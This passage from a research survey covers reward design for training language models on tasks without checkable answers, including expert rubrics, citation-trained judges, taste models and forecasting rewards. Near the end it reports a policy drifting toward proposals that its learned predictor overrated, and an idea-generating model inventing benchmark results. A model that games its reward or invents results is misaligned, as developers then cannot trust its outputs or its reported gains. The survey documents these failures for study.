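| After two rounds | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 |

The first round mostly taught the model to do well on the rubrics it had practised on. Its score on those rose by 2.9 points, but it fell by 3.4 on the second set and didn't change on the third. The second round recovered the loss on the second set and added 1.2 points on the third, which is the best sign that the model learned something broader. Li and colleagues rank the writers by their lowest score, which puts the trained model at 9.6, ahead of Opus 5.5 at 9.4. But Opus got its lowest score on rubrics that only the trained model had practised on, and the two are level on the third set.

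In the other two domains, the researchers ran only one round and tested with the kind of rubrics used in training, so their results are weaker evidence. The model's score for continuing stories from public-domain books rose from 2.8 to 8.2, while the best other model, Claude Opus 5, scored 6.8. Its score for writing sections of Wikipedia articles rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, far below GPT-5.6's 8.9. Li and colleagues suspect that the model or the training judge was too weak. The model may also have lacked the facts, because the task supplied only a title and a heading.

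The researchers also compared the trained and untrained models' writing blind. They preferred the trained model's writing 16 times to 2 on sections of their own papers and 19 times to 1 on stories. The margins are large, but the researchers had designed the method and knew what it was supposed to improve. They did not compare the trained model's writing with the human originals.

The story rubric scores also didn't reflect a change in sentence length that many readers would notice. Sentences in the human stories averaged 17 words, and the model's averaged 13 before training and 27 after it. Li and colleagues then added a second reward, computed by a short program, for matching the human originals in sentence length, punctuation and similar features. The model's average fell to about 20 words, and the rubric score was 8.2 with or without the second reward. Li and colleagues acknowledge that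 the rubrics don't fully capture expert quality and may favour the model trained on them.

### A hundred graded searches

For some tasks, developers can't get experts' finished work. Few people publish their search queries, for example, or the research ideas they decided against. An expert can instead judge a limited number of a model's outputs, and the developer can build a reward from those judgements.

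Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, did this at the investment company Vanguard, for a model that turns questions into search queries. Experts graded about 100 of the model's queries and explained their grades. The researchers condensed the explanations into four weighted criteria, such as keeping the names and dates in the question, and had a judge model apply them during training. The reward was

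$$R = a\,R_{\text{search}} + (1-a)\,R_{\text{expert}}$$

where $R_{\text{search}}$ depends mainly on how high the passages containing the answer appear in the results.

They wanted a dense reward, meaning one with many possible values, so that fewer groups would have equal rewards, which give GRPO no training signal. If each of $G$ outputs succeeds with probability $p$, a pass-or-fail reward gives the whole group equal rewards with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$. With a 10% success rate and eight outputs, this happens in 43% of groups. In a trial before training, only 6.5% of groups had unequal rewards under a pass-or-fail score, compared with 41.4% under the graded search score and about 44% when the experts' criteria were added to it.

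When trained on the graded search score alone, the model found a passage with the answer among the top three results for 71.9% of questions, no better than searching for the original question unchanged. Adding the experts' criteria raised this to as much as 74.0%. So although the search score supplied most of the variation in the rewards, it improved the searches only when combined with the experts' criteria. Two judge models not used in training also gave slightly higher marks to the answers based on these searches. But the test used general-knowledge questions, so it doesn't show that 100 grades can capture specialised financial judgement.

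### One researcher's taste

The methods described so far learn a standard that many experts share. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) try to learn what a single researcher likes. They collected 400 real requests for research ideas and had five language models each propose an answer to every request. *TIGER* defines a person's taste as their ratings of these 2,000 ideas, from −2 (strong dislike) to 2 (strong liking). Only two of the five "researchers" were people, both at PhD level. The other three were language models that scored the ideas on qualities such as novelty and feasibility.

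A separate reward model learned to predict each researcher's ratings, and its score then helped to train an 8-billion-parameter policy. Before scoring an idea, the system rewrites it in neutral language, so that confident wording doesn't earn credit. The reward is

$$R = s_{\text{taste}} - p_{\text{quality}} - p_{\text{format}} - p_{\text{length}}$$

where $p_{\text{quality}}$ is the sum of five penalties from a judge model, each between 0 and 1, for unfaithfulness to the literature, lack of novelty, infeasibility, insignificance and incoherence. Suppose an idea has a taste score of 4.5 but loses 0.5 for novelty and 0.25 for feasibility. If it is also 3,000 characters long, halfway between the length where the penalty begins and the length where it reaches its maximum of 2, it loses another point and ends with 2.75.

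The reward models learned something specific to each rater, but those trained on the two researchers' ratings mostly learned what the two had in common. Given two ideas that the first researcher had rated differently, the model trained on that researcher's ratings ordered them correctly 76.6% of the time, compared with 74.7% for the model trained on the second researcher's ratings. For the second researcher, the figures were 80.0% for the model trained on their own ratings and 74.6% for the other. Reward models trained on the language models' ratings were much worse at predicting either researcher's ratings, at between 46% and 67%, although they also received different input.

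The two researchers preferred their own policy's ideas to those of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, in 19 and 17 of 30 comparisons each, or 36 of 60 in total. Chance alone would produce a total at least that high about 8% of the time. Gu and colleagues also tested whether a researcher prefers the policy trained on their own taste to one trained on someone else's. The matched policy won in all six pairings, but only the language models, not the researchers, took part in that test.

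The general quality checks seem to have mattered more than the personal reward. In tests judged by GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the three models, the full system beat a version without the quality judge in 69 of 76 comparisons, and a version without the taste reward in 51. A reward for one person's taste apparently still needs a separate check for vague or unoriginal ideas that the reward model scores highly. Nobody carried out any of the proposed research, so the experiment tests only whether the ideas suit a researcher, not whether they are good.

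### Does the reward detect quality or authorship?

When a reward is learned from pairs of expert and model texts, the label on each text records who wrote it. The reward could therefore learn to detect machine writing without measuring quality. AI-generated texts do contain cues that make them detectable. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon detects 97% of fully AI-generated texts, and that two other leading models can usually name the company whose model wrote such a text.

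Damani and colleagues ran into this problem when they gave their discriminator whole stories. It relied heavily on length, and the lengths of the policy's stories swung widely during training. They solved the problem by giving the discriminator only summaries of each story's plot, style and tone. The summaries remove the easy cues, but they also omit most of what makes one sentence better than another.

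*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) tested whether Pangram, a detector of AI-written text, could also judge writing quality. The text that Pangram rated less machine-like counted as its choice for the better one. In one set of pairs, each with a human text and an AI text, it was right every time. When both passages were written by people, an award-winning author and a student imitating that author, it was right 47.3% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

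Their own reward model had learned from about 1,000 AI paragraphs and the versions that professional writers made by editing them. It was right on 67.3% of the human pairs. Its training examples had also set machine text against text that a person had improved, yet it learned something that applied to human writing alone. (OpenAI's o1, without this training, did equally well on those pairs.)

Li and colleagues offer a similar reply for RL-XAR. They grouped human papers by writing quality and compared their rubric scores with those of GPT-5.6's versions. The best papers scored 1.39 points higher than GPT-5.6's, the middling ones 0.95 higher and the weakest 0.37 higher. Rubrics that detected only authorship would not be expected to give higher scores to better-written human papers, so these rubrics must measure some quality. But even the weakest papers outscored GPT-5.6's, either because they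 really are better written or because the rubrics give some credit for sounding human.

Experts could settle this by comparing the weakest human sections with GPT-5.6's without knowing who wrote them. If they preferred GPT-5.6's sections but the rubrics scored the human ones higher, the rubrics would be partly rewarding human authorship.

### Do the examples set a limit?

The other objection is that a model that learns from examples can't become better than those examples. The discriminator's formula supports this, because once the policy produces each feature as often as the experts do, everything scores 0.5 and the reward no longer favours any change. RL-XAR is likewise meant to stop when it finds no gap between the policy and the experts. In Cai and colleagues' poetry test, the policy still won far fewer than half its comparisons.

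One response to this limit is to combine the learned reward with another that doesn't have it. In Damani and colleagues' bug-fixing experiment, the discriminator controlled the style of the edit, while the tests rewarded every additional correct fix. This works only for qualities that a developer can check.

Rubrics offer another way to surpass the experts' examples, because they measure qualities instead of resemblance. For instance, a model's section can be more economical than the expert's. Several models scored above the human score of 10 on some of Li and colleagues' rubrics. But GPT-5.6 scored 11.5 on the second set and 8.5 on the first, so a score above 10 on one set doesn't mean that the writing is better than an expert's.

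Chakrabarty and colleagues' fine-tuned models beat trained writers, but not the authors whose books the models had learned from. Even beating those authors might not fully answer the objection, since an important writer's next book may depart from everything in the earlier ones.

A better experiment would train a policy only on work of middling quality. Experts would then compare its output with those examples and with the best work in the field, without knowing the source of each piece. If they consistently preferred the policy's work to the examples, that would show that a policy can surpass the work it learns from. The policy would have to write worse than the examples at the start, because otherwise it might beat them using abilities it already had.

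## Rewards from a field's verdict in citations and reviews

Scientists judge one another's work when they cite the papers they build on and score the papers they review, and databases hold these verdicts for millions of papers. In a March 2026 paper, later revised, Tong and colleagues turned citations into a reward for two models, a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. One model, Scientific Judge, judges papers, and the other, Scientific Thinker, proposes research ideas.

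### Training a judge on citations

Tong and colleagues define a paper's potential impact as its expected total citations over all future years. Nobody can observe that total, so they used the counts available around the end of 2025. They took 2.1 million papers from before 2025 on arXiv, a site where researchers post their work, and paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date. The citation counts in each pair had to differ by at least 8 and by at least 30% of the higher count. A paper with 30 citations could be paired with one that had 20, but not one that had 22. This gave 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

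The judge reads the two titles, abstracts and dates, reasons in writing and answers A or B. It gets a reward of 1 for naming the more-cited paper and 0 otherwise, and GRPO compares eight attempts at each pair. This is an ordinary verifiable reward, except that the correct answers come from the citations of thousands of researchers who weren't trying to label training data.

The main test had 1,000 pairs of papers that were not in the training data, with wider gaps of at least 32 citations and 50%. Training raised the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B from 69.7% to 82.7%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% without any such training. A lead of 1.1 points on 1,000 pairs could easily be chance. In the March version the trained judge scored 80.6% and the best untrained model, Gemini 3 Pro, 75.7%, so newer general models had nearly caught up within months. (The test seems to have changed as well,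 since the untrained Qwen model's score also rose between versions, from 66.3%.)

### Answers that change with the order

Models often favour whichever option comes first, so the researchers showed each pair in both orders and counted an answer only if it was right both times. A model that guesses at random each time scores 25%, and one that always picks the first paper scores 0. A model that chooses a paper at random and picks it again when the order is reversed scores 50%.

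Accuracy can therefore rise a lot without any gain in taste. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 5.3% before training and 61.9% after. Learning to stick to a guess would by itself have raised its score to 50%, so consistency could account for about 45 points of the 57-point gain.

Larger models started well above 50%, but the same effect could have helped them. If half of Qwen3-30B's original misses were pairs where its answer changed with the order, settling those pairs at random would have added about 7.6 of its 13 points. The real share may be lower. Measuring accuracy in a single order, before and after training, would separate the two kinds of gain.

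### New papers, other fields and other verdicts

Tong and colleagues also tested the judge on other papers and other kinds of verdict.

| What the judge had to predict | Pairs | Qwen3-30B before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers through 2024 | 1,000 | 69.7 | 82.7 |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7 | 83.1 |
| Citations, biology papers | 160 | 65.0 | 70.6 |
| Review scores at ICLR, a machine-learning conference | 611 | 76.8 | 88.5 |
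| Attention online and in the news | 599 | 78.1 | 86.3 |

The 2025 papers matter most, because a model may have memorized which older papers became famous. In one example, the judge's explanation for choosing Open3D, a software library, includes the claim that the paper has more than 10,000 citations. Qwen3-30B can't have memorized papers published after its release. On 194 pairs of such papers, from September to December 2025, training still raised accuracy from 69.6% to 81.4%, so the judge did learn something about what researchers go on to cite.

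Some of the improvement carries over between fields. A model trained only on computer science improved from 64.4% to 70.9% in physics and from 79.9% to 83.3% in mathematics. The biology result is weaker evidence, because a gain of 5.6 points on 160 pairs is only nine pairs. The paper's March version reported a much larger biology gain, from 45.0% to 71.2%. Nearly all of the difference between the two gains comes from the untrained model's higher score in the later version.

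The ICLR result is less impressive than it looks because the pairs were easy. The researchers kept only papers from the top and bottom tenth of each year's ratings, and the median gap was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. Telling a top-rated paper from a bottom-rated one takes less taste than choosing between two good ones. The attention scores count mentions in places such as social media and newspapers. Tong and colleagues say this is not a measure of quality, so a judge that gets better at predicting the scores has probably learned something about popularity.

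Two further tests checked whether the author's reputation or the topic could explain the gain. The first used 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer scientist and came from the same subfield and the same three months. The second used another 245 pairs whose subjects were closely related, as judged by text similarity. Training still added between 8.3 and 11.8 points for the two Qwen3 models, so reputation and broad topic don't explain the gain, though two papers on one topic can still differ in how fashionable their methods are.

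### A tournament of ideas

Scientific Thinker reads the title and abstract of a recent paper and proposes a follow-up study in the same form. Scientific Judge can only compare, so the ideas for each paper enter a round robin, in which the judge compares every idea with every other. If the policy writes $G$ ideas and idea $i$ beats $w_i$ of the others, its reward is

$$r_i=\frac{w_i}{G-1}$$

Suppose there are four ideas. One beats all three of its rivals and scores 1. Another beats two of the other three and scores 0.67, a third beats one and scores 0.33, and the last scores 0. GRPO turns these into advantages of about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. (In the experiment the policy wrote eight ideas per paper, which makes 28 comparisons.)

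Every comparison has one winner, so the average reward is always 0.5. As with pairwise choices between stories, training reinforces the best idea in a group even when all of them are bad, and the average reward doesn't measure whether the ideas are improving.

The researchers had three leading models of the time, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, vote on which of two ideas would get more citations. For 200 papers, the trained 30-billion-parameter model's idea beat the idea from the same model before training 81.5% of the time. When the researchers repeated the training with a 4-billion-parameter judge that had not been trained on citations, the win rate was 73.0%. For 200 later papers, the two rates were 83.0% and 70.5%. Training the judge on citations therefore helped, but well over half of the improvement over an even 50% came without it.

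The trained model also won 54.2% of its contests against the three leading models, up from 30.3% before training. The same three models judged the contests, so each voted on its own ideas.

The jury had some credibility, since its majority vote picked the more-cited paper in 84.4% of pairs from the judge's own test. But those papers reported real results, while Scientific Thinker's abstracts describe results that nobody has obtained. Given *The Invisible Leash*, which argues that training rarely takes a model beyond what it could already do, Scientific Thinker proposed a bonus for exploring unlikely answers. Its abstract states that the method works in mathematics, programming and science. Gemini preferred this idea to the untrained model's partly because it was "better-branded". Language models graded all the ideas and nobody carried any of them out, so the win rates measure how citable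 the proposals sound, not whether they would hold up in an experiment.

### What citations measure besides merit

Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, argue that Scientific Judge can often choose correctly by recognising a popular topic or an impressively worded result, because it learns from pairs of papers with different aims. They wanted a reward that measures how good an idea is for a given research goal. They had a language model extract the goal and the idea from about 100,000 computer-science papers, leaving out the results, and sorted the papers into five levels by citations per year. The lowest level covered papers with up to about 0.3 citations a year, and the highest covered those with at least 40.

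Their reward model predicted the right level 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5, and was within one level 90.6% of the time. They used it to train an 8-billion-parameter model. Three language models compared each new idea with the published one for the same goal, and the share of new ideas that at least two of them judged impactful rose from 30.66% to 51.66% with this training. Fine-tuning on the published ideas alone had lowered the share to 26.61%.

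All three evaluators found that the reward helped, but they differed widely on how good the ideas were. GPT-4.1 rated 81.8% of the final ideas impactful, while GPT-5.1 rated only 19.9% impactful. The model also invented results, even though results were left out of its training data. For example, its idea for detecting fake faces shown to a camera includes made-up record scores on two benchmarks.

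A goal-by-goal comparison also doesn't correct for other reasons people cite papers, such as usefulness as a tool and fame. Scientific Judge correctly predicted that the Open3D library would have more citations than a new method for filling in sparse 3D scans. Everyone who uses a library may cite it, whether or not it contains a new idea. The judge also correctly picked Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models over a framework for extracting information from text, but its explanation included "brand power" as one reason, which has nothing to do with scientific merit.

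Luck matters too, because early citations attract later ones. *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (Ke, Ferrara and colleagues, 2015) describes a model by the historian of science Derek de Solla Price in which a paper's chance of getting the next citation is proportional to the number it already has. If two equally good papers start with one citation each, and every new citation goes to one or the other by this rule, then by the time they have 100 between them, every split from 1–99 to 99–1 is equally likely. Two thirds of those splits are wide enough for Scientific Judge's main test, where the more-cited paper would count as better even though the two are equally good.

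Real citations can't be that random. If luck alone decides a pair, a judge has a 50% chance of getting it right, so if a judge scores 82.7% on average, luck can decide at most about 35% of the pairs. This calculation doesn't limit how much fashion or fame affects citations, because a judge can learn to predict both.

### Papers that wait for recognition

Citations may also come too late for the reward to count them. Ke and colleagues studied "sleeping beauties", papers that attract little notice for years and then a great deal. They measured the delay by drawing a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to those in its best year, and adding up how far the paper fell short of the line:

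$$B=\sum_{t=0}^{t_m}\frac{\ell_t-c_t}{\max(1,\,c_t)}$$

Here $c_t$ is the number of citations in year $t$, $\ell_t$ is the height of the line in that year, and $t_m$ is the year with the most citations. $B$ is 0 for a paper whose yearly citations climb steadily from 0 to 20 over ten years, and 90 for a paper that gets none for ten years and then 20 in the next.

Across 22 million papers, $B$ varied continuously, with no gap between ordinary papers and sleeping beauties. A 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on a paradox in quantum mechanics was among the extreme cases in physics. Many of the other extreme cases became influential more than 50 years after publication, often in a different discipline.

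*"Smart Girls" versus "Sleeping Beauties" in the Sciences* (2016) calls delayed recognition "more or less rare" and says that most well-cited papers earn the bulk of their credit within three to five years. Van Raan's earlier work, summarised in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015), found that a deeply neglected paper's chance of being discovered falls rapidly over time. Ke and colleagues likewise found low values of $B$ for the vast majority of papers. Early citations are therefore a reasonable guide to the typical paper, but for a reward it matters more whether the papers recognised late have something in common.

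Citations seem to be slow to reward novel research. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, examined research articles from 2001 in every field. They counted a paper as novel if its references combined journals that no earlier paper had combined, giving more weight to journals with little in common. Only 11% of papers made any new combination. Their summary on VoxEU compares the most novel 1% of papers in each field with papers that made no new combinations. Over 14 years, the highly novel papers had 40% higher odds of being among the most cited 1% in their field. Over periods shorter than three years, they were less likely to reach that group, and their advantage appeared only from the fourth year. Moderately novel papers took at least nine years to gain an advantage. The highly novel papers' success came from citations in other disciplines, since their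 own field did not cite them unusually often.

One of Wang and colleagues' examples is a 2004 paper that described how to image brain tissue by shaving off one thin slice after another inside an electron microscope. It later became important to attempts to map the brain's wiring, but it did not reach the top 1% in biology until 2012.

The papers in Scientific Judge's data had very different amounts of time to collect citations. The oldest arXiv papers had more than 30 years, and those from late 2024 had about one year. For the test on 2025 papers, the researchers used citation counts from July 2026, so those papers had between about 7 and 19 months. This is the best test of whether the judge can predict citations it couldn't have seen, but the counts cover the early period in which highly novel work is at a disadvantage.

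The papers Kale and colleagues used had at least 14 months to collect citations, and most had years. But averaging citations over a paper's whole life penalises papers that are slow to gain them. A 2010 paper with no citations for ten years and then 40 a year for six averages 15 a year, which puts it in the second-highest level, although its current rate would put it in the highest.

### The objection from dissent

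People admire great scientists' taste partly because those scientists saw value in what their colleagues dismissed. A reward for agreeing with the field would seem to discourage a model from doing the same. The evidence on novelty gives this objection some support, since a judge trained on early citations would learn to underrate the kind of paper that does best in the long run.

But dissent has value only when it turns out to be right, and current models are not good at producing dissent that does. *HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) had a model propose ideas using only papers from before June 2023, then scored each idea by the citations and publication venue of the most successful similar paper from the next 30 months. Among ideas the model developed from existing papers, those a language model rated as more novel tended to score lower (correlation −0.29). Jiang warns that training idea generators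 to score well with such judges could produce proposals that sound impressive but contain little.

An idea that nobody took up scores 0 on this measure, however good it was, so the measure penalises dissent. Jiang acknowledges this "conformity bias". Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) offer a partial answer in *IdeaTaste*. Experts reviewed AI proposals alongside papers from 2026 without knowing which was which, and the proposals whose ideas no human paper shared did worst. The experts may have had the same blind spots as their fields, but the simplest reading is that today's models are usually wrong when they depart from what researchers are doing, and that learning the field's view would improve them.

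That wouldn't give a model the taste of someone who is ahead of the field. The reply to this objection has to be that the model should learn the verdict that lasts. Hume trusted admiration that had outlived changes of fashion, as admiration for Homer had after two thousand years. By that standard, a neglected paper that later changes its field is a success, and a model rewarded for predicting the eventual verdict would have to learn to disagree with the current one. Tong and colleagues similarly define impact as total citations with no time limit, but their data mostly can't measure this, and they name delayed impact as a limitation.

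More time would not be enough, because a comparison records only which paper won, not by how much. Suppose a bold idea has a 10% chance of getting 1,000 citations and otherwise gets 5, while a safe idea always gets 50. The bold idea's expected count is 104.5, so it has about twice the impact by Tong and colleagues' definition, but it loses nine comparisons out of ten. A judge trained to name the winner learns to pick the safe idea, and the round robin then rewards the policy for proposing safe ideas. Wang and colleagues found that citations vary more among highly novel papers than among other papers, so highly novel papers are gambles of roughly this kind. A developer could correct this by training the judge to estimate the expected number of citations, although a few very highly cited papers would make such estimates unreliable.

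The time limit is harder to remove. A developer could train only on papers at least 20 years old, but the training data of any current language model shows which of them became famous, so the model could score well from memory. A clean experiment needs a model trained only on text written by, say, 2005. It would learn from how papers from earlier decades had fared by then, and predict which papers from 2005 have lasted. The most useful test would be pairs in which one paper had more citations after three years and the other had more after twenty. If the model picked the second paper more often than chance, it would have learned from the field's past judgements to disagree with its early judgement of newer papers.

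## Rewards from what happens later

A citation count is a delayed signal, but it still reflects what other researchers thought. Other outcomes depend much less on opinion, such as whether a change makes a program faster or whether a minister resigns by June. A reward based on such outcomes could grade a model's choices even when no human or machine judge can tell in advance which choice is better.

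Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, measured how much ratings of research ideas change after the ideas are carried out. In an earlier study, experts had rated ideas for new ways of prompting language models, some written by researchers and others by an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Si and colleagues randomly assigned ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent an average of 103 hours carrying one out and writing a short paper about it. Fifty-eight reviewers then scored the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

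| Score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas started ahead on every measure but finished behind on all of them. With only 43 projects, chance could explain why they finished behind, but it is unlikely to explain why their scores fell more steeply.

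Before an idea was carried out, reviewers often assumed that the method would succeed and judged how interesting that would be. Afterwards they could see the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high running costs. Reviewers had been excited about one AI-generated idea because it included having native speakers rate the outputs. This was too expensive, so the researcher used a judge model instead. A reviewer then complained that nobody had checked the outputs by hand. Researchers replaced human evaluation in this way for six AI-generated ideas and no human ones, though leaving out those six doesn't change the findings.

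For the AI ideas, excitement scores before the work had a moderately negative correlation with excitement scores after it. A policy rewarded for the first score would have learned little about the second. The ideas all concerned prompting and the agent used a 2024 model, so the size of the fall in scores may not apply to current models. But the experts who overrated the ideas were well qualified, and a reward model trained on their first ratings would have learned to make the same mistake.

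### When experience teaches judgement

Seeing outcomes doesn't always improve judgement. In the 1950s, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well. He learned from the training school's statistics that his assessments predicted almost nothing, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. Gary Klein, another psychologist, studied fire commanders, who usually think of a single plan, imagine how it would go and act on it, often very well.

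In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein agreed on when to trust an expert's intuition, although they had expected to disagree when they compared their work. The environment must be regular enough to predict, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those regularities. The Global Crisis Blog (2009) describes the second condition more fully as long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Nurses in one neonatal unit, for example, could spot infections before the blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Infections have regular signs, and the nurses soon learned from the tests whether they had been right.

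Larrick and Feiler point out in *Expertise in Decision Making* that the two conditions are connected, because experience gives accurate feedback only when the task is predictable. If luck mostly decides the result, a good choice often ends badly and the feedback is misleading.

The same conditions apply to a reward. Training can't teach a model to predict something that the available information doesn't help to predict. But a developer can get around slow feedback in a way that a person can't. If a model's training text ends in April, the developer can ask it in December to predict an event from August and reward it immediately, because the outcome is already known.

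### Forecasts as training data

Forecasting research relies on this trick. The policy states a probability $p$ that something will happen, and $y$ is 1 if it did and 0 if it didn't. The Brier score is the squared error, $(p-y)^2$, so lower is better, and the reward is the same number with a minus sign. If the true probability is $q$, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

The forecast affects only the term $(p-q)^2$, which is smallest when $p$ equals $q$, so forecasters can expect the best (lowest) score when they report the probability they actually believe. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% gets an average score of 0.21, forecasts of 50% and 90% both get 0.25, and a forecast of 100% gets 0.30.

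A reward of 1 for a correct yes or no doesn't have this property. If "yes" is correct 70% of the time, it earns 0.7 on average regardless of the confidence the policy states, so the reward doesn't train the policy to express uncertainty. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that such a reward will produce an overconfident model.

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes training a 14-billion-parameter model with the Brier reward on questions from a prediction market, where people bet on events. The paper reports that the model matched or beat OpenAI's o1 in accuracy and was much better calibrated, meaning that events it called 70% likely happened closer to 70% of the time.

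Prediction markets have few questions, and most are yes-or-no, so a model that reasons badly still gets the right answer half the time. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) instead uses language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into 52,000 questions with short answers, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. The model being trained gives an answer and a probability $p$ that it is right. A correct answer scores $1-(1-p)^2$ and a wrong one scores $-p^2$.

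This reward encouraged the policy to give up on hard questions. If its best guess has a 10% chance of being right, giving that guess with an honest probability of 10% earns only 0.01 on average, while answering "Unknown" with a probability of zero earns 0. The policy trained on this reward answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Chandak and colleagues therefore added 1 point for a correct answer, which raises the average for that guess to 0.11. The bonus doesn't depend on $p$, so an honest probability still earns the highest average reward. "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%, and accuracy improved.

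The resulting 8-billion-parameter model had a better Brier score than OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on 302 later questions, though some larger models were more accurate. Its calibration also improved on three tests of knowledge and reasoning unrelated to forecasting. This is some evidence that the model learned something general about when it is likely to be wrong, and not just test-taking skill.

Questions about the past can reveal their own answers. More than 40% of the questions that Chandak and colleagues' pipeline selected contained the answer, and training with these leaks made the model worse. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) warns that resolved questions may also appear in a model's original training data. *FutureWorld* (2026) avoids the problem by using live questions and waiting for the answers. Its forecasts improved over eight consecutive days of training.

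Other 2026 projects trained a larger model or let the model do its own research. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* describes how the forecasting company Mantic trained GPT-OSS-120B on about 10,000 questions. The model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, just above Gemini 3 Pro's, on a scale where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Without Mantic's research summaries and forecasting tools, it gained about 3 points instead of 7. In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), a small open model trained on about 2,100 questions finished slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at about 5% of the cost. Its advantage was largest when the market was uncertain. Both comparisons were with general models that newer ones have since replaced.

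In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to search the news and forecast the same event on several dates before it was settled. This turned 1,028 events into 3,965 training tasks. Accuracy on new events rose from 41.6% to 50.5%, and the Brier score, summed over all the possible answers, fell from 0.731 to 0.626 (lower is better). A version trained on one date per event scored 0.668.

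To find out what the model had learned, Ye and colleagues gave the articles it had found to other models. These models all forecast slightly better with its articles than with the untrained model's, by 0.011 to 0.016. When the trained and untrained models were given the same articles, the trained one did better by about 0.06. So training had improved how the model interpreted articles more than how it searched for them. It still forecast less well than the market, as did the larger models in the comparison.

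### How GRPO can spoil an honest forecast

The Brier score rewards honest forecasts, but GRPO can undo this when it divides by the spread of the rewards. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and the policy's forecasts cluster around 70%. If the event happens, the group's higher forecasts score better, and each extra point of probability raises the reward in proportion to 2 × 0.3, or 0.6. If it doesn't happen, the lower forecasts score better, and each point less raises the reward in proportion to 2 × 0.7, or 1.4. The upward push is weaker but comes more often. Since 0.7 × 0.6 and 0.3 × 1.4 are both 0.42, the pushes cancel without the division, and the forecasts stay at 70%.

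Dividing by the spread makes the upward and downward pushes equally strong. Upward pushes outnumber downward ones seven to three, so the forecasts drift towards 100%.

Ye and colleagues prove a more general version of this for questions with several possible answers. They also trained models with and without the division. With the division, the forecasts became too extreme and their scores got steadily worse. The share of correct top answers hardly changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

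Mantic and Chandak's group also left out the division, but this may not be enough. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that long training on outcomes can push forecasts towards 0% or 100%, which it takes as a sign that the model isn't searching and reasoning properly. It suggests stopping training early.

Forecasting is also easier to reward than most decisions. A forecaster finds out what happened whatever the forecast was, but someone who makes a choice usually sees only the result of that choice. *Narrow Decision Models* gives the example of sending a message to one of several departments. If the message goes to the wrong department, the result shows that it was wrong but not which one was right. Similarly, a researcher who drops a project never learns what they would have found.

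### Predicting experiments instead of running them

Si and colleagues suggested training a model on past experiments to estimate how well an idea would work, and using its estimates as a reward. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried something close to this in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B to propose changes to how a small language model is trained, such as a different schedule for the size of its updates. Testing a proposal directly requires training the small model from scratch and measuring how well it predicts text. Lin and colleagues estimate that testing all 25,600 proposals in a typical reinforcement learning run this way would cost more than $16 million.

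They had OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol predict each proposal's gain instead, with the results of 100 real experiments in its prompt. Three times during training, they ran 31 to 38 of the proposals the predictor rated highest and added the results to its prompt. The project used 200 real experiments and cost about $56,000, including training the policy.

They then ran proposals for tasks not used in training. The table shows the average real gain for ordinary models, which write from left to right, and for diffusion models, which fill in masked text. The two columns use different units.

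| Source of the proposals | Ordinary models | Diffusion models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B before training | −7.9 | −4.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B with 300 past results in its prompt | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol with 300 past results in its prompt | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B after training | 17.1 | 7.1 |

The trained policy beat the model that had supplied its rewards. On ordinary models, it reduced prediction error by 1.3%, and the share of its proposals that did harm fell from 70% to 39%.

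But one family of models accounts for much of the 17.1. Without that family, the average is 4.4, against 3.1 for the best alternative. Across all the ordinary models, the trained policy did better than GPT-6 Sol with past results in only 52% of cases. It seems to have learned to find occasional large gains more than to choose better every time.

Given two of the policy's proposals for the same task, the predictor picked the one that did better between 61% and 69% of the time. This was accurate enough for training, but only because the researchers kept adding results. In a version limited to the original 100 records, accuracy fell from 72% early in training to 37% by step 128, which is worse than chance. The policy had moved towards proposals that the predictor overrated, as Gao and colleagues' policies did with learned reward models.

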